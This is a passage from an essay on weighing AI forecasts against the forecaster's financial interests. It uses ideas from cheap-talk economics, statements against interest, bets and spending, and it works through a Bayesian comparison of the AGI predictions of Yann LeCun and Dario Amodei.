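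Subtracting the whole bias can produce a larger error than believing the forecast. In Cai and Wang's experiment, a receiver who heard "5" and knew that the sender wanted an answer 4 too high might have subtracted 4 and chosen 1. That would have been 2.25 too low on average, while believing the message would have been 1.75 too high. In the coin-jar experiment, even the guessers whose advisers had no conflict guessed too low, so someone who responded to a disclosure by cutting their guess further could easily have ended up further from the truth.

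People tend to discount selectively. LeCun questions the motives of AI safety researchers, his critics can question his, and both can be right. But someone who discounts only one side's claims will move toward the other side's view without learning anything about AI.

### Evidence that needs less of a discount

Arguments that readers can check and data that outsiders can test need no discount, because their value doesn't depend on who presents them. A company can still choose which data to publish, so what it leaves out may matter. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. In that situation, a listener has reason to be suspicious of silence. If a laboratory publishes how many hours its agents work but not how often they succeed, readers should suspect that the success rate is less impressive.

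A *statement against interest* would hurt the speaker if people believed it, so the speaker's interest can't explain it. François Chollet made one when he praised a rival method while asking people to back his own. It is hard to tell whether some statements, such as executives' warnings of catastrophe, really would hurt the speaker.

Someone who accepts an even bet that AGI will arrive by 2030 presumably thinks the chance is above 50%, since they lose money if it doesn't. But the bet is good evidence only if the stake is large compared with the person's financial interest in the forecast. If a bold forecast adds $5 million to the value of an executive's shares, the executive can lose a $100,000 bet and still come out ahead. Forecasters may also not care much about winning $1,000 in a world that AGI has transformed. The doubter can solve this by paying the forecaster $1,000 now, with the forecaster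 paying back $2,000 if AGI has not arrived by the deadline.

Spending usually involves much larger sums, but it is harder to interpret. A company that orders $50 billion of computing clearly expects someone to use it, but the customers might want AGI or just better office software. The money may belong to investors, in which case the executive who spends it risks less than the total suggests. Spending is most informative when it contradicts what the company says. Salesforce's investment in Anthropic suggests that Salesforce takes very capable models more seriously than its chief executive's remarks about "hypnosis" imply.

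Contract terms show what a company was willing to give up and what it insisted on keeping. They are weaker evidence than spending because each term is a compromise and because lawyers guard against events that nobody expects. Microsoft's fight to remove its AGI clause is hard to interpret for both reasons.

Views that someone held before they had an interest are the weakest of these kinds of evidence, though still useful. An old paper can show that money did not create an opinion, but not that the opinion was right or that the person would have kept it for so long without the money.

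### One procedure, two speakers

A fair reader asks the same questions about every forecast, in the same order. What is the claim, and which parts can be checked? Who gains if people believe it? Did the forecaster hold the view before having a stake in it, or lose anything by stating it? How accurate were the forecaster's earlier predictions? The reader estimates the two probabilities and multiplies the odds only after answering these questions.

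LeCun and Amodei are useful to compare because they disagree about the same technology. The hypothesis here is that systems built around LLMs will match people at nearly all cognitive work by the end of 2030. Amodei's forecasts imply that it is true, and LeCun's imply that it is false.

| Question | LeCun | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| What is the claim? | LLMs will not reach human-level AI | AI will beat almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 |
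| What can a reader check? | His arguments about text, planning and errors | Trends in what models can do |
| Who gains? | AMI Labs, which sells investors an alternative | Anthropic, which needs to keep raising money |
| Did the view come first? | Yes, he held it by January 2022 | Partly: he co-wrote a 2020 paper on how models improve with scale, which gave no date for AGI |
| How have earlier predictions done? | Wrong that text could not teach a model about objects on tables | Early, by perhaps a year, about AI writing code |

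LeCun's interest deserves only a small discount, since he said the same thing four years before he had a company, AMI, to fund. But his statement is weak evidence even without the discount. He kept his view of text after his own example failed, which suggests that he would probably call LLMs a dead end even if they were about to succeed. If the chance of hearing this from him, before allowing for AMI, is 95% if LLMs will fail and 80% if they will succeed, his statement moves a reader from 50% to 54% against LLMs. Allowing for AMI might raise those chances to 96% and 82%, which still gives 54%.

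Amodei's forecast deserves a larger discount because he gave his date when he was already running a company that needed investors to believe it. A researcher with his knowledge and no stake might, for example, have a 90% chance of predicting AGI this soon if the hypothesis about LLMs is true and a 30% chance if it is false, because a forecast based on measured trends can change when the trends do. That researcher's forecast would raise a reader's confidence in the hypothesis from 50% to 75%. For Amodei, the chances might be 95% and 60%, so his forecast would raise the reader's confidence only to 61%.

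On these numbers, accounting for interest reduces the effect of Amodei's statement by 14 percentage points and LeCun's by less than one, yet Amodei's should still move the reader more. Together, the two statements leave the reader at about 57% in favor of LLMs. The inputs are judgments, and other people will reasonably choose different ones. Someone who thinks Amodei would predict AGI soon almost regardless of what his laboratory found could replace the 60% with 90%. His statement would then move the reader only to 51%, a smaller effect than LeCun's.

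The reader still has to weigh the arguments without counting the same evidence twice. Someone who has checked LeCun's case on visual perception and found it fairly strong shouldn't become much more confident in it just because LeCun believes it.

The discount should also be set for each claim rather than for each person. When LeCun announced AMI's funding, he also gave a more optimistic date for his own method than he had before. Because that date came at the same time as his financial interest, it should be discounted more like Amodei's forecasts than like LeCun's view of LLMs.
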